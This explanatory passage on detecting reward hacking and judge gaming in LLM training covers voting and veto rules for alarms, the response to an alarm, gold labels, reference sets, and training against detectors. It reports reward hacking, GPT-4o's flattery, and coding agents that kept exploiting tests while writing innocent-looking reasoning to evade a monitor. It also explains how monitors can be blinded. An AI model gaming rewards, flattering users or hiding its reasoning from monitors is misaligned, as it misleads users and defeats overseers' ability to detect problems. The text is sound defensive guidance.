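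An operator should therefore look for signs that depend on different assumptions, such as a format test and a survey of returning users. Afrin and Shihab similarly recommend using an exact checker and a held-out judge as anchors rather than two closely related language models.

Counting votes can go wrong when the signs aren't equally able to detect a problem. Suppose an operator checks each new version of a chatbot using disagreement within two panels of judges and a format test. Each sign gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy versions. If the chatbot learns a layout that every judge rewards, each panel has only a 10% chance of raising an alarm, while the format test has an 80% chance. This table shows how often two rules would raise an alarm if the signs were independent:

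| | Any sign | At least two signs |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy version | 14% | 0.7% |
| Layout that all the judges reward | 84% | 15% |
| A problem that each sign detects 60% of the time | 94% | 65% |

The two-sign rule rarely gives false alarms, but it misses the layout problem, which only the format test can detect. This is worse if the panels always agree with each other, because they then form a majority by themselves and the format test can never change the outcome. The GPT-4o launch had a similar problem. Many results were favourable, but they came from tests that weren't designed to detect flattery.

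The any-sign rule is better at catching problems, but a 14% false-alarm rate is too high if each alarm stops a training run. The operator can lower it to 5% by making each sign strict enough that its own false-alarm rate is about 1.7%, though each sign will then miss more problems. It may be better to match the response to the strength of the evidence, by having someone read some outputs after any one sign and pausing the run after two unrelated signs.

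Adding the signs into a single score has much the same weakness as voting. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a weighted sum lets many small gains outweigh one rare but serious violation. A veto prevents this, but a veto based on a noisy sign blocks good work. Vetoes are therefore best for signs that are rarely wrong, such as a perfect score on a test set that includes a test no legitimate solution can pass.

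Averaging over topics can also hide a problem. Li simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, even when a strong judge graded 30% of the outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading. Each separate monitor needs a higher alarm threshold to limit the total number of false alarms.

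### Responding to an alarm

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes recent detection methods for lacking a plan for what to do after a detection, though a bad plan can be worse than none. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, and the benefit came from a part of the system that had no formal guarantee.

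The first response should therefore take little effort and be easy to undo. An operator can save the current model and pause training, choose among fewer answers, or stop launching changes justified only by the proxy. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o problem on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

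Jarmak warns that demanding a higher proxy score in response puts more pressure on a measure that has just become suspect. If the best-scoring outputs are the ones exploiting a shortcut, a higher cut-off will select more of them.

The operator should then check whether the judge has changed. Li has the current judge keep regrading a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, and attributes the alarm to the judge if its scores move relative to the labels before the main alarm or soon after it. The method identified a silent update to the judge in all 60 runs, and a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120.

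If the judge hasn't changed, the next step is to read the highest-scoring outputs from before and after the sign began to rise, preferably for the same prompts. The score is most likely to overstate the quality of these outputs, and a reader who notices a shortcut in them can count how often it appears in the rest of the log.

### Spending a few gold labels

A small number of gold labels can usually show whether a model has become much worse, but can't rule out a slight decline. The operator can take random prompts, show an expert the old and new models' answers in random order, and ask which is better. If experts prefer the new answers only 30% of the time, about 50 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the decline. If experts prefer the new answers 45% of the time, the same chance requires about 780 pairs.

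Labelling only the outputs on which the judges disagree misses mistakes that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab cite 2022 work by Gleave and Irving, which found that choosing examples this way to train reward models did no better than choosing at random. A sensible split is to use most of the labels on random prompts and the rest on high-scoring outputs that the judges agree about, and to analyse the two groups separately.

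Choosing when to label can matter more than choosing which outputs to label. Li increased the share of outputs sent to an expensive judge as evidence of a problem accumulated. This approach cost 21–28% as much as grading everything with that judge and still detected a decline confined to one topic, though more slowly. For the faintest declines, it did no better than grading at a fixed rate on the same budget.

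Gold labels can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes software that turned reviewers' comments on contracts into labels. When the records lacked a certain piece of text, the software marked the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it wasn't. As a result, an agent lost points for correctly noticing missing tax clauses. When a handful of labels will decide whether to withdraw a model, the reviewers' original comments are worth reading.

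### Why old cases keep looking healthy

Li's fixed set is good at detecting changes in the judge because the chatbot can't affect the set. For the same reason, the set can't show that the chatbot has got worse. Suppose a judge agrees with human labels on 85% of a set of old answers, almost none of which contain self-praise. If the chatbot learns to praise itself and the judge rewards this, the judge will still agree with the human labels on 85% of the old answers while overrating most of the new ones.

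Jarmak recommends keeping a reference set fixed long enough to compare versions and separately checking whether it still resembles current work. Once it doesn't, the operator should start a new series instead of quietly replacing some of the cases. The operator could also keep the prompts fixed and collect fresh answers from each version. Fresh answers can reveal new shortcuts, but they need new labels, and someone still has to grade them for the right thing. For example, OpenAI tested the updated GPT-4o directly, but its evaluations did not detect the flattery.

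### Training against the alarm

An alarm becomes less informative once it helps decide which outputs are kept. Suppose a model games the judge in half of its outputs on a hard task, and the detector from the earlier example flags 42% of all outputs. The operator has the model retry until an output passes without a flag. Only about 19% of the accepted outputs are now gamed, which is a real improvement. But the flag rate has fallen from 42% to zero because every accepted output had to pass the detector. It therefore can't reveal the gaming that remains.

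Further training can make this worse by teaching the model to game the target in ways the detector misses. Jarmak describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI trained coding agents against a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the agents kept exploiting their tests but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. Google accidentally penalized Gemini's reasoning, which similarly led the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. In OpenAI's experiment, weak pressure at first improved both the agents' abilities and their behaviour, but the results didn't establish how much pressure is safe.

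The pressure can also come from people. Jarmak notes that a team judged by how rarely its monitor raises an alarm may gradually rewrite its prompts and filters until the warnings stop. An operator can still use some detectors to filter outputs or shape the reward, but should keep at least one sign out of training, retries and the choice of which version to release.
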